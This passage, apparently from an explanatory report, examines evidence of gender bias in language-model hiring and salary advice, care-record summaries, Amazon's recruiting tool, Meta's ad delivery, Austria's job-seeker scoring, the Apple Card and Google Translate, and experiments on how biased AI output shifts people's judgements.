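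3. **Pay:** it offers Emily $78,000 and Jacob $80,000.

Emily is 14% more likely to get the job but earns 2.5% less if hired. An audit of hiring alone would find discrimination against men, and one of pay alone would find it against women. Averaged over all 100 applications, including rejections, Emily's pay is higher ($62,400 against $56,000). But neither injustice makes up for the other, because the men who miss out on jobs and the women who earn too little are different people.

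The model answers each question without any record of the other two, so its answers need not be consistent. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question carries an obvious risk of a biased answer. A question about whether to hire a woman carries that risk. A request for a salary figure looks more like the salary surveys in the training data, in which women earn less. This would explain the split, but the study didn't test it.

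All four newer models tested by Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) also suggested lower pay for women. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, they asked each model 20,000 times what salary a job candidate should aim for in a negotiation, signalling gender only through first names and pronouns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. The average was $5,820, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone accounts for about two thirds of it.

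Each of these models also took part in at least one of the hiring tests.

| Model | Yes-or-no audit (Gao and colleagues) | Scores in Japanese (Hoffstedde and colleagues) | Salary advice (Born and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | Women higher | $15,915 less for women |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Women favoured by 0.53 points | No clear gap | $1,594 less for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No clear gap | Women higher | Less for women |
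| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | Not tested | Less for women |

None of the four models favoured men in hiring, but all four recommended lower salary requests for women than for men. The tests used different jobs and languages, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the split between hiring and pay that Gerszberg and colleagues found in earlier models persists in newer ones.

Born and colleagues also had the models rank 25 things a candidate could negotiate for, without giving them any information about children or family. The odds of ranking remote work higher were 2.3 times as large for women, and the odds of ranking stock options higher were 1.6 times as large for men. These differences closely followed the views of 500 US adults about which terms suit a traditional caregiver and which suit a traditional breadwinner (absolute correlation of 0.71).

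Women may value flexible work more than men on average, which would make the advice a reasonable guess. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is discrimination even if the average is correct. They also point out that preferences depend partly on what workplaces have offered women in the past. The study measured only the advice, so it can't show that anyone asked for less money because of it.

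Earlier work found smaller pay gaps. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), Llama 3's recommended salaries for women and men differed by an average of 3.75% when the prompt gave little more than a name and an occupation, but by only 1.17% when it also included a biography. The model seems to have relied more on gender when it had less information about the person. Other details of the request can affect the recommended salary far more. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), GPT-4o's average figure changed by about $22,000 depending on whether the employer or the employee was asking.

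### Summaries of care records

Paired tests can also show what a system leaves out. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested four models that summarise social workers' notes. The notes described 617 older people receiving care from a London local authority, and Rickman made a second version of each with the gender swapped. The models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

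Two of the four models dated from 2019 and showed some differences between women and men. The other two, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in tone, topics or wording, while Gemma showed the largest differences of the four.

Gemma used 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health in its summaries of men than in those of women. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex", often in the phrase "complex medical history", 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one case, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's summary of the same notes mentioned only "health complications". Rickman found just 18 invented medical terms in all the models' summaries, so the difference came mainly from Gemma leaving out women's conditions.

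Software that scores the tone of a text rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative than those of women because the summaries of men described illness more fully. In a care system that allocates help by need, these fuller descriptions could get men more help, although the tone score alone would suggest a bias against them.

Rickman didn't test whether care managers would make different decisions after reading the summaries. Llama 3 also wrote the gender-swapped notes, which might have made it easier for the model to summarise them evenly. Even so, the contrast with Gemma shows that a model's release date doesn't reliably indicate how biased it is.

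Old medical text is a plausible source of some bias in care, because doctors long treated heart disease as mainly a male problem. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, GPT-4 wrote 15,000 practice cases covering 15 heart and circulatory conditions. For 14 of the conditions, it overrepresented men by an average of 30% compared with US patients. The researchers also swapped the gender in 50 real patients' notes, and GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy differed significantly between the two versions.

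### Why did the hiring result reverse?

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training moved models from repeating old patterns to favouring women and minorities, and then towards neutrality as the methods improved. OpenAI's models fit this account. They favoured men in 2023 and women in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026.

But the first step of that account depends on a single model, GPT-3.5, and other tests found a preference for women in models of about the same age. Gerszberg and colleagues found one in Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which both came out in 2023. Hoffstedde and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 itself favoured women in all three industries covered by *JobFair*, a 2024 test of ten models. Some of the apparent reversal may therefore come from differences between tests, or between versions of GPT-3.5.

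The best evidence on post-training comes from comparing the same models before and after it, since both versions share the same pretraining data. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten such pairs. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants with different qualifications, across 177 occupations, and each résumé stated the applicant's gender. Being a woman raised the odds of selection by 2.6% before post-training and by 13% after it.

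The researchers correctly describe this as a roughly fivefold amplification, but part of the growth in the gender effect came from the models choosing less randomly. Before post-training, they chose almost at random. Post-training also made them three to five times as responsive to education, experience, grades and skills.

Comparing the effect of gender with that of qualifications removes most of this problem. Being a woman counted as much as about 1.2 extra years of education before post-training and 1.3 afterwards. Its effect relative to grades or technology skills rose by 40 to 50%. Post-training therefore strengthened the preference for women, but by much less than a factor of five. The pretrained models already slightly favoured women, so post-training didn't reverse a preference for men.

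The same data show that women's larger advantage in female-dominated occupations came from pretraining. In the pretrained models, women had almost no advantage in the most male-dominated occupations and about 5% better odds in the most female-dominated ones. After post-training, their odds were about 12% and 16% better, respectively. Post-training raised women's odds across occupations but left the difference between male- and female-dominated ones roughly unchanged.

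It's less clear what in post-training causes this effect. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* compared stories about workers that the open model OLMo 3 wrote at different stages of training. Relative to the pretrained model, the odds that a worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage of post-training and 3.1 times as high after the last. But the examples used in the first stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, a difference too small to explain the change.

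A few examples about discrimination could influence a model's decisions more than thousands of pronouns. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that about 6% of the safety examples in the same training data mention gender, and some of those argue for equal standing. To find out whether these examples cause the preference, researchers would have to remove them and retrain the model.

Post-training doesn't change every measure of bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports scores for a smaller OLMo model on CrowS-Pairs, one of the stereotype tests used in the biography experiment. After the first stage of post-training, the model preferred the stereotyped version of sentences about gender about 65% of the time, and the later stages barely changed that figure.

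There are three other possible explanations for the preference for women:

- **Newer training data.** Recent text contains more discussion of discrimination in hiring, which could explain why the pretrained models already leaned towards women. It can't explain the change within each matched pair.
- **Names.** A list of popular women's names might suggest younger or better-educated people than the list of men's names. But Wang, Shen and Thaler used no names at all. And when Rozado added a line stating each applicant's gender, the share of women chosen rose from 56.9% to 58.9%.
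- **Artificial résumés.** Language models wrote the CVs in Rozado's test, and ChatGPT is known to make women younger and less experienced when it writes résumés for them. Rozado avoided that problem by using every CV under both a man's and a woman's name. Gerszberg and colleagues also found a preference for women with real résumés.

Tests with artificial applicants may still overstate how much gender matters in practice, because the applicants are often so evenly matched that a slight preference can decide between them. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 real applications with the names removed. GPT-4o gave 68.4% of women and 68.2% of men a score at or above its median, while Llama 4 Maverick did so for 51.8% of women and 55.8% of men. This wasn't a paired test, so the gap for Llama could reflect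 real differences between the applicants. The researchers work for Eightfold, which was comparing these models with its own hiring product. But the results suggest that the preference for women depends on the application showing the applicant's gender.

### What a preference for women means for the claim

Recent language models do not favour men in hiring decisions, which contradicts the simplest version of the claim about training data, that a model trained on an unequal past will favour men. The gap between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, released 14 months apart, also makes it hard to argue that training data locks models into that preference.

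Old patterns persist in less obvious places. Models prefer women most strongly for jobs that mostly women already do, advise them to ask for lower pay and steer them towards flexible hours. Developers may have corrected the most commonly tested decision but missed others that are rarely tested. The correction also may not extend to programs trained only on one employer's past decisions, as Amazon's recruiting tool was, because these don't necessarily go through comparable post-training.

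A preference for women is unequal treatment, just as a preference for men is, because two people with the same record get different results. Suppose a woman and an equally qualified man compete for each of 1,000 jobs, and a model chooses women at the rate Rozado found. Women would get 569 of the jobs and men 431, so 69 men would lose a job because of their gender. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans sex discrimination in employment against men as well as women.

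The models' preference for women is hidden from applicants, and it applies even to nurses and secretaries, jobs in which women are not scarce. Both facts weaken the argument that the preference compensates for women's past exclusion. Wang, Shen and Thaler did find a slightly larger advantage for women in better-paid occupations, where that argument is strongest. However, an employer who wanted to compensate women could say so openly and limit the policy to jobs in which they are scarce.

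## Reports and rulings on systems in use

Outside the laboratory, companies and public agencies use software to make decisions about real people, and outsiders mostly learn how it behaves from leaks, complaints and legal disputes. A few of these cases come up in almost every discussion of gender bias in AI. The evidence behind them varies a lot, and in one case the regulator rejected the accusation.

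### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, Amazon began building software to find promising job candidates on the web and rate them from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five anonymous sources who knew the project. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men, and tracked about 50,000 terms.

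By 2015, Amazon had realised that its models weren't scoring candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often.

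A male majority among the applicants isn't enough to explain why the program penalised the word "women's". If 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each, a program that predicted who got hired would learn nothing useful from the word. It would learn to penalise the word if Amazon had hired a smaller share of the women than of the men. It could also learn to do so if it searched the web for people who resembled past applicants, because the word would be rarer on those applicants' résumés than on the résumés of qualified people in general. Dastin's account doesn't specify which of these happened.

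It's also doubtful that the age of the résumés was the problem. In 2018, men still far outnumbered women in technical jobs at Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, so a model trained only on the newest applications would probably have favored men in much the same way. The case is good evidence that a program can learn to prefer men from a mostly male workforce, but weaker evidence that the tool brought back a norm the industry had abandoned.

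Amazon's engineers edited the models to ignore the terms they had found, but couldn't rule out that the models would discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were close to random.

Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, which Amazon didn't dispute. Without records of the scores and the hires, nobody outside the company can tell whether any woman lost a job because of the tool. When the story appeared in 2018, Amazon was using a much reduced version for chores such as deleting duplicate profiles, and a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity.

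The case is mixed evidence for the claim about developers. The people who built the tool noticed the bias within about a year, before anyone outside had complained, but they couldn't be sure they had removed it.

### How an auction sorts jobs by gender

Facebook can show a job advert mostly to men even when the employer wants everyone to see it. Whenever there is room for an ad on someone's screen, the software of Facebook's owner, Meta, holds an instant auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that picks the winner:

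$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{quality score}.$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. Suppose a sawmill bids $2 per click, and Meta predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women will click. Leaving the quality score aside, showing the ad is worth 2.4 cents for a man and 1.6 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is always worth 2 cents, the sawmill wins every auction for a man and none for a woman.

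In practice, the value of competing ads varies, which softens the effect. If the best competing ad is worth 1, 2 or 3 cents equally often, the sawmill wins two thirds of the auctions for men and one third of those for women. With equal numbers of women and men online, men get 67% of the views, although they would make only 60% of the clicks if everyone saw the ad. This can happen without anyone at the sawmill or Meta intending it.

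Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that real job ads can reach mostly men or mostly women even when they target the same audience. They advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook at the same time, with the same target audience and bidding strategy, and asked Facebook to optimize for clicks. They ran five versions of each ad, with different stock photos. The audience for the lumber ads was over 90% male, while the audience for the supermarket cashier ads was up to 85% female.

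Competition from other advertisers can't explain those differences, because all the job ads faced the same competitors, but it does have a separate effect on who sees an ad. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% men at the highest, which is consistent with ads costing more to show to women. An employer with a small budget may therefore reach fewer women, whatever the job.

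The skew could also arise before anyone reacted to the ad. Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures about 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. In a test aimed at all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible male pictures and about 45% men for the invisible female ones. Facebook's software had apparently classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested.

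Men may see more ads for lumber jobs because they are more likely to want those jobs and be qualified for them. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) accounted for qualifications by comparing pairs of jobs with similar requirements but a different mix of men and women, such as driving for Domino's and driving for Instacart. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, matching the difference between the two companies' existing drivers. LinkedIn showed no such skew, so an advertising platform can deliver these ads without it.

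Facebook's system learns mostly from recent behaviour rather than from an old archive of text, but its predictions could be up to date and still hold women back. A woman who never sees an ad for a mechanic's job can't click on it, so the platform gets little evidence that women like her would. Ali and colleagues point out that she also can't find out which ads she isn't being shown, whereas anyone can pick up a newspaper aimed at someone else. It is unknown whether this loop makes the skew grow over the years, because their experiments lasted only about a day.

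### Meta's settlement and the European rulings

Meta changed its ad delivery system after a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. The case concerned housing ads, but Meta voluntarily included job and credit ads in the change. Its software now compares the gender mix of an ad's views with that of all ad views among the people the advertiser targeted. If men account for half of all ad views in that group but only 40% of the ad's views, the gap is ten percentage points, and the software adjusts the bids to narrow it. The settlement requires a gap below ten points for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views.

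Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads with and without this correction. The correction reduced the gap but raised the cost per person reached, so the same budget showed the ad to fewer people. The settlement counts views rather than people and doesn't require the disadvantaged group to gain. An ad that once reached 600 men and 400 women could reach 400 of each and pass. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget themselves, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method. The extra cost therefore comes from Meta's design rather than from fairness in general.

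In December 2022, after the settlement, lawyers for the truckers' group Real Women in Trucking (2022) asked the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to investigate Meta for gender and age discrimination in how it shows job ads.

In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness placed real job ads on Facebook in several countries in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic were men, and 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher were women. These figures resemble those from 2019, but the ads and countries differed, so they don't show that the skew stayed the same.

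The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule had put one gender at a disadvantage. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, set out the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing job ads counts as a service under Dutch equal treatment law. Tests by Global Witness created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to refute but did not. The institute held that Meta must monitor its system for stereotyping and take steps against it.

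This reasoning puts the burden of proof on the company that has the data. Global Witness only had to show a pattern, not explain how the algorithm worked. Meta acknowledged that the algorithm may use data on gender, and pointed out that advertisers can't target job ads by gender. But the experiments by Ali and colleagues show that the skew appears even without such targeting.

France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It recommended measures to make job ads non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to report on them. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options, according to NDTV's article of the same title.

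### The Austrian employment service's scores

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced in October 2018 that it would score job seekers by their chances of finding work. The scores would help decide who got training and other support. Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed the system from official documents. It learned from social security records and from what job seekers had told the AMS, including their work history, age, gender, health and care duties. It then sorted people into three groups:

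- **Group A** had a better than 66% chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months. They would get less support, because they would probably find work anyway.
- **Group C** had a less than 25% chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years. The AMS would send them to an outside organisation for cheaper support.
- **Group B** was everyone else, and would get most of the expensive help.

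The model added up a number for each characteristic and turned the sum into a probability p through

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\text{sum of the person's numbers}.$$

In the AMS's published example, being a woman lowered the score by 0.14. Care duties also lowered it, but only for women. The head of the AMS explained that care duties hardly affected men's job prospects.

A man with a predicted chance of 68% falls into group A, while a woman with the same record gets 65% and falls into group B, where she is entitled to more help. If the same deduction applied in the two-year model, it would have the opposite effect near the bottom of the scale. A man at 27% would stay in group B, while the matching woman, at 24%, would fall into group C. Whether a lower score helps or hurts a woman therefore depends on where she is on the scale and what the service does with the score.

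In *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, Kayser-Bril (2019) argued that the deduction was very likely illegal under anti-discrimination law. The AMS defended the model as capturing the "harsh reality" of the labour market. It said that "an accurate picture" of reality can't in itself be discriminatory (mind, 2018).

This defence has some merit. If employers really do treat women worse, a model that ignores gender will overestimate women's chances, and a service that aims to help those most in need may overlook them. But the AMS planned to use low scores to withdraw expensive support as well as to grant it. Allhutter and colleagues warn that this could make a bad prediction come true. A woman in group C gets less training, stays unemployed for longer, and her record becomes part of the data for the next update. A rule that women and men should get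 equal funding could have limited the damage, but Austria dropped it.

The defence also assumes that the model describes the labour market accurately. Allhutter and colleagues note that an average for all women is wrong in sectors where employers prefer women. The AMS's contractor reported precision of 80% to 91% for the groups it chose to list. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) tested a reconstruction of the model on young job seekers in Vienna and found that it was right for only 67% of them. About two thirds of these people didn't find work by the short-term definition, so predicting failure for everyone would have been about as accurate.

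The version of the model that Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt unexpectedly gave young women higher scores than young men. Young women did find work more often, by 9 percentage points, but the model put the difference at 19 points. Among people who didn't find work, it wrongly placed women in the high-chance group more often than men, also by 19 points. Those women would have missed out on support because the model overestimated their chances. Correcting the predictions afterwards nearly removed the gap between women and men, with a modest loss of accuracy.

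Even the 9-point difference needs careful interpretation, because a 90-day job counts as success. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that women may take more short-term jobs. If so, the model would record them as doing well even though they returned to the employment service a few months later.

Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, after a test phase but before the planned national launch, so none of this had time to show up in the real labour market. The AMS had to delete the system and its data. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The court found that the system didn't make prohibited automated decisions because advisers could overrule the scores. The ruling was about data protection and didn't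 settle whether the scores discriminated against women. The head of the AMS said in The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* that it won't revive the tool because too much time has passed.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain why. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

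The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated for more than a year and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It analysed the issuing bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results. It found no rule that treated women differently and no neutral rule that had an unlawful effect. For every person who had complained to the regulator, the bank could give lawful reasons for its decision, such as a credit score, existing debts or missed payments.

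Couples who share their money often don't share a credit history. One spouse may be named on the mortgage and hold several cards, while the other has a single card. The regulator did criticise the bank for poor customer service and for making people wait six months before appealing against a credit limit. The bank ended the wait soon after the complaints.

The finding is strong evidence against the accusation in the tweets, because it rests on a very large set of real decisions, while the tweets rested on a few couples. But a comparison of people with equal credit records can miss the effect of old norms. Suppose, using invented figures, that 75% of men and 50% of women have a mortgage in their own name, and that the bank gives a limit of $10,000 to people with a mortgage and $4,000 to everyone else. Men would get $8,500 on average and women $7,000, yet the comparison would find no gap, because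 the bank treats men and women with the same history identically.

Until Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, American lenders typically asked even women with full-time jobs for a male co-signer. The regulator also wrote that income, assets and credit history still reflect past discrimination, and that lenders who test new models on old lending data can perpetuate it. Goldman Sachs briefly tried to make up for limited credit records by looking at some rejected applicants' past purchases from Apple, but stopped because the extra data didn't make its decisions more accurate.

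### Translation and the missing pronoun

A translator sometimes has to add a gender that the original doesn't specify. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", and Spanish needs either "el doctor" or "la doctora" for "the doctor". A program that always gives the most likely translation will pick the same gender every time. Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi write in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that translations into Spanish typically make the doctor male and the nurse female.

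Google had faced this criticism for years, including over the Turkish sentences about a doctor and a nurse. In December 2018, Google Translate began to show both a feminine and a masculine version of some translations. It did this for single words such as "surgeon" when translating from English into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, and for phrases and sentences when translating from Turkish into English. In 2020, Google introduced a method that first translates as usual and then rewrites the result in the other gender, and it extended the paired versions to translations from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English.

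Showing both versions works well for a short phrase and avoids the question of which workforce figures to match, but it doesn't extend easily to longer texts. A paragraph about five workers of unspecified gender has 32 possible combinations of genders, and a reader wants one translation. The second method also doesn't change the original translation model, so its first translation can stay as stereotyped as before.

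### Where the 44% figure comes from

The widely repeated claim that 44% of AI systems show gender bias comes from a collection of cases like these. The Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership tracks publicly reported examples of bias in machine learning. Smith and Rustagi, who worked there, counted about 133 biased systems across many industries from 1988 onwards. Of these, 59 showed gender bias, and 34 of those 59 also showed racial bias.

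The collection included only systems that someone had already reported as biased, so 44% is the share of known bias cases that involved gender, not the share of all AI systems with gender bias. Dividing the 59 gender cases by the number of systems in use would understate the share of all systems, because nobody has tested most of them and some of the untested ones are surely biased.

The collection includes face recognition, medical software, translation, and speech recognition that works less well for women, so the figure isn't a rate for hiring tools either. Smith and Rustagi also report the kinds of harm the 59 systems did, and say that 61.5% of them allocated resources unfairly. But 61.5% of 59 isn't close to a whole number. All six of their percentages for types of harm fit a total of 117 systems, so they probably describe a different group of systems.

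The cases that reach the public aren't a random sample, either. Amazon's tool became known because insiders talked to a reporter. Facebook's skew can be measured because the platform tells advertisers how many women and men saw an ad. The Austrian model became public because a state agency had to answer questions from parliament and an ombudsman, and the Apple Card complaints spread because prominent men compared their credit limits with their wives'. An unmarried woman turned down by a private lender has no spouse's result to compare with her own. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Dastin that job applicants may not know an employer used software.

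A single well-documented case can prove that a kind of bias is possible and show how it works, but even many cases can't show how common it is or whether it is becoming rarer. A rise in reported cases could mean more bias, more software in use or more journalists looking for it.

### Auditing the whole process

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) used full records to examine about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency between September 2017 and September 2022. Staff at the agency search a commercial database, TalentClue, with filters and keywords, then choose a shortlist by hand.

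Women and men had nearly the same results overall, so an audit that looked only at the total would have missed two gaps. In jobs with mid-range salaries, women were 79% as likely as men to reach the shortlist, just below the 80% threshold that US regulators use as a rough warning sign. For women aged 46 to 55, the figure was 77%.

The records also cover enough years to show a trend, which is rare for a system in use. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Lock-in predicts the opposite, but the smaller gap doesn't show that the software improved, because staff may have changed how they searched or different people may have applied. The records don't include candidates' skills or experience, and 24% don't give a gender. TalentClue's maker also kept the matching method secret, even from the agency that relied on it.

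The law only partly requires this kind of testing. The EU's AI Act treats AI used in employment as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the requirements for risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release until 2 December 2027. Existing equality law applies in the meantime, as the Dutch ruling against Meta shows. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Research that Galdón-Clavell cites found that only 5% of the employers covered had posted an audit, and that 96% of the posted audits reported passing results. Employers with bad results have more reason not to publish, so the posted results are probably better than the results for all the tools would be.

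## Experiments on people who see biased output

A hiring program can keep women out of jobs without changing anyone's mind, but a social norm depends on what people believe and expect. Automated systems can therefore hold a norm in place only if seeing their output moves people towards the outdated picture it presents. In the recycling equations, k is the rate of this movement. If k is zero, society changes at its usual speed, even if the models lag far behind.

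Exposure experiments find such shifts within minutes, but there is much less evidence about how long they last.

### How people pick up a system's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. The first task had correct answers and did not involve gender. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A program trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

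The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were so inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% of them switched to "sad", it learned a 3% bias. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it answered "sad" every time, because the answers had no other pattern to learn and the more common one was always its best guess.

A new group of 50 people then did the task alone for 150 rounds and with the program for another 300. In each of those 300, they gave an answer, saw the program's and could change their own. They changed 33% of the answers that differed from the program's. Another group, who saw other people's answers instead, changed only 11%.

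The first answers in each round matter more because participants gave them before seeing the program's. The share of these answers that were "more sad" rose from 50% when people worked alone to 61% in the last 50 rounds with the program. It didn't rise significantly in the group who saw other people's answers. When participants believed the program's answers came from a person, the share reached only 55%, so some of the influence came from believing the answers came from an AI.

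In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going right. One algorithm overstated the percentage by 25 points on average, and people who used it increased their own overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7. They had picked up about 8% of its bias after 30 rounds. An algorithm that was always right instead made people more accurate, reducing their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, both effects grew with practice.

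### Pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot then asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, a commercial system, for 100 pictures of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85 of them and women in only 12, although women hold more than half of these jobs in the United States.

They randomly assigned 100 people to two groups of 50. In each of 100 rounds, everyone first saw photographs of six people and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, for two and a half minutes in total. The control group looked at fractals (abstract geometric patterns). Both groups then repeated the first task. The table shows how often they chose each kind of person, in percent.

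| Person chosen | Generated pictures: before | Generated pictures: after | Fractals: before | Fractals: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 27.3 |
| White woman | 14.9 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Asian man | 14.7 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Asian woman | 20.2 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| Black man | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Black woman | 11.1 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| Any man | 53.7 | 58.4 | 49.2 | 47.8 |

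The share of choices that went to White men rose by 5.8 percentage points after people saw the generated pictures and fell by 1.1 points after they saw the fractals. The difference of about 7 points is a medium-sized effect (0.46 standard deviations), but the groups were small, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points.

The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing men from the effect of seeing White people, because almost all the pictures showed White men. Relative to the control group, the share for men overall rose by 6 points, but the share for White women fell by only half a point. Most of the women's loss was among Asian women.

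The 6-point change is a little under a fifth of the gap between people's earlier choices (54% men) and the pictures (88% men). This would suggest a k near 0.2, enough to slow social change noticeably in the recycling equations. But k describes a whole population over a whole generation of models, while the experiment tested people who had just spent two and a half minutes looking at pictures of financial managers.

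### Six pictures and a percentage

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, audited a later version, Stable Diffusion XL, and then tested how its pictures affected people. They generated 10,000 pictures for each of 32 professions. Men made up about 90% of the people pictured in 16 of the professions, including doctor and professor, while the nurses and secretaries were mostly women.

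When the request was just for "a person", 65% of the pictures showed men. Women and men were equally common in a sample of 88,714 faces from the training data, so the researchers conclude that the data can't fully explain the skew. As with the engineers' captions, this comparison may overstate how much the generator contributes to the skew, because the sample included captions with words such as "woman" and "man", not just "person".

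AlDahoul and colleagues also built a version of the generator that produces images of women and men about equally often. They trained 12 variants, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and had software pick one at random for each picture.

For the test on gender, participants saw six pictures of people in one profession: accountant, mathematical scientist or tailor. Some saw six men drawn by the original generator, and others saw three men and three women drawn by the modified one. They then estimated what percentage of people in that profession in the United States are men. Another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures. Compared with them, people who saw six men gave higher estimates and people who saw the mixed set gave lower ones.

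The researchers call the lower estimates less biased, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. If 70% of the people in a profession are men and the public correctly estimates 70%, seeing pictures of three men and three women will make the estimate worse. The experiment shows that six pictures can move an estimate in either direction.

Half of the participants believed that an artist had made the pictures, and their answers didn't differ significantly from those of people who knew that an AI had made them. In the task with sad and happy faces, however, the AI label increased the program's influence. This may be because the program in that task answered the same question as the participants, so its reputation mattered, whereas a picture of an accountant isn't a judgement about accountants in general.

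### Search results and hiring choices

Search engine rankings can also shape how people picture a job. For *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main language of each of 52 countries. Men made up a larger share of the results in countries with more gender inequality (a correlation of 0.50).

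They then showed 130 people in the United States sets of pictures labelled as search results for four jobs that few Americans know: chandler (candle maker), draper (cloth seller), peruker (wig maker) and lapidary (gem cutter). Each participant saw 90% men for some jobs and 50% for others. The search for "person" had produced these shares in very unequal and very equal countries, respectively.

Before seeing the pictures, participants mostly guessed that a person in one of these jobs would be a man. The mostly male pictures left that guess almost unchanged, with 31% guessing a woman afterwards, compared with 58% after the balanced pictures. The skewed results therefore mainly preserved an assumption that balanced results would have removed. In a second experiment, with 137 people, mostly male pictures strengthened the assumption, but pictures with 70% women shifted people's assumptions about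 three times as far in the other direction.

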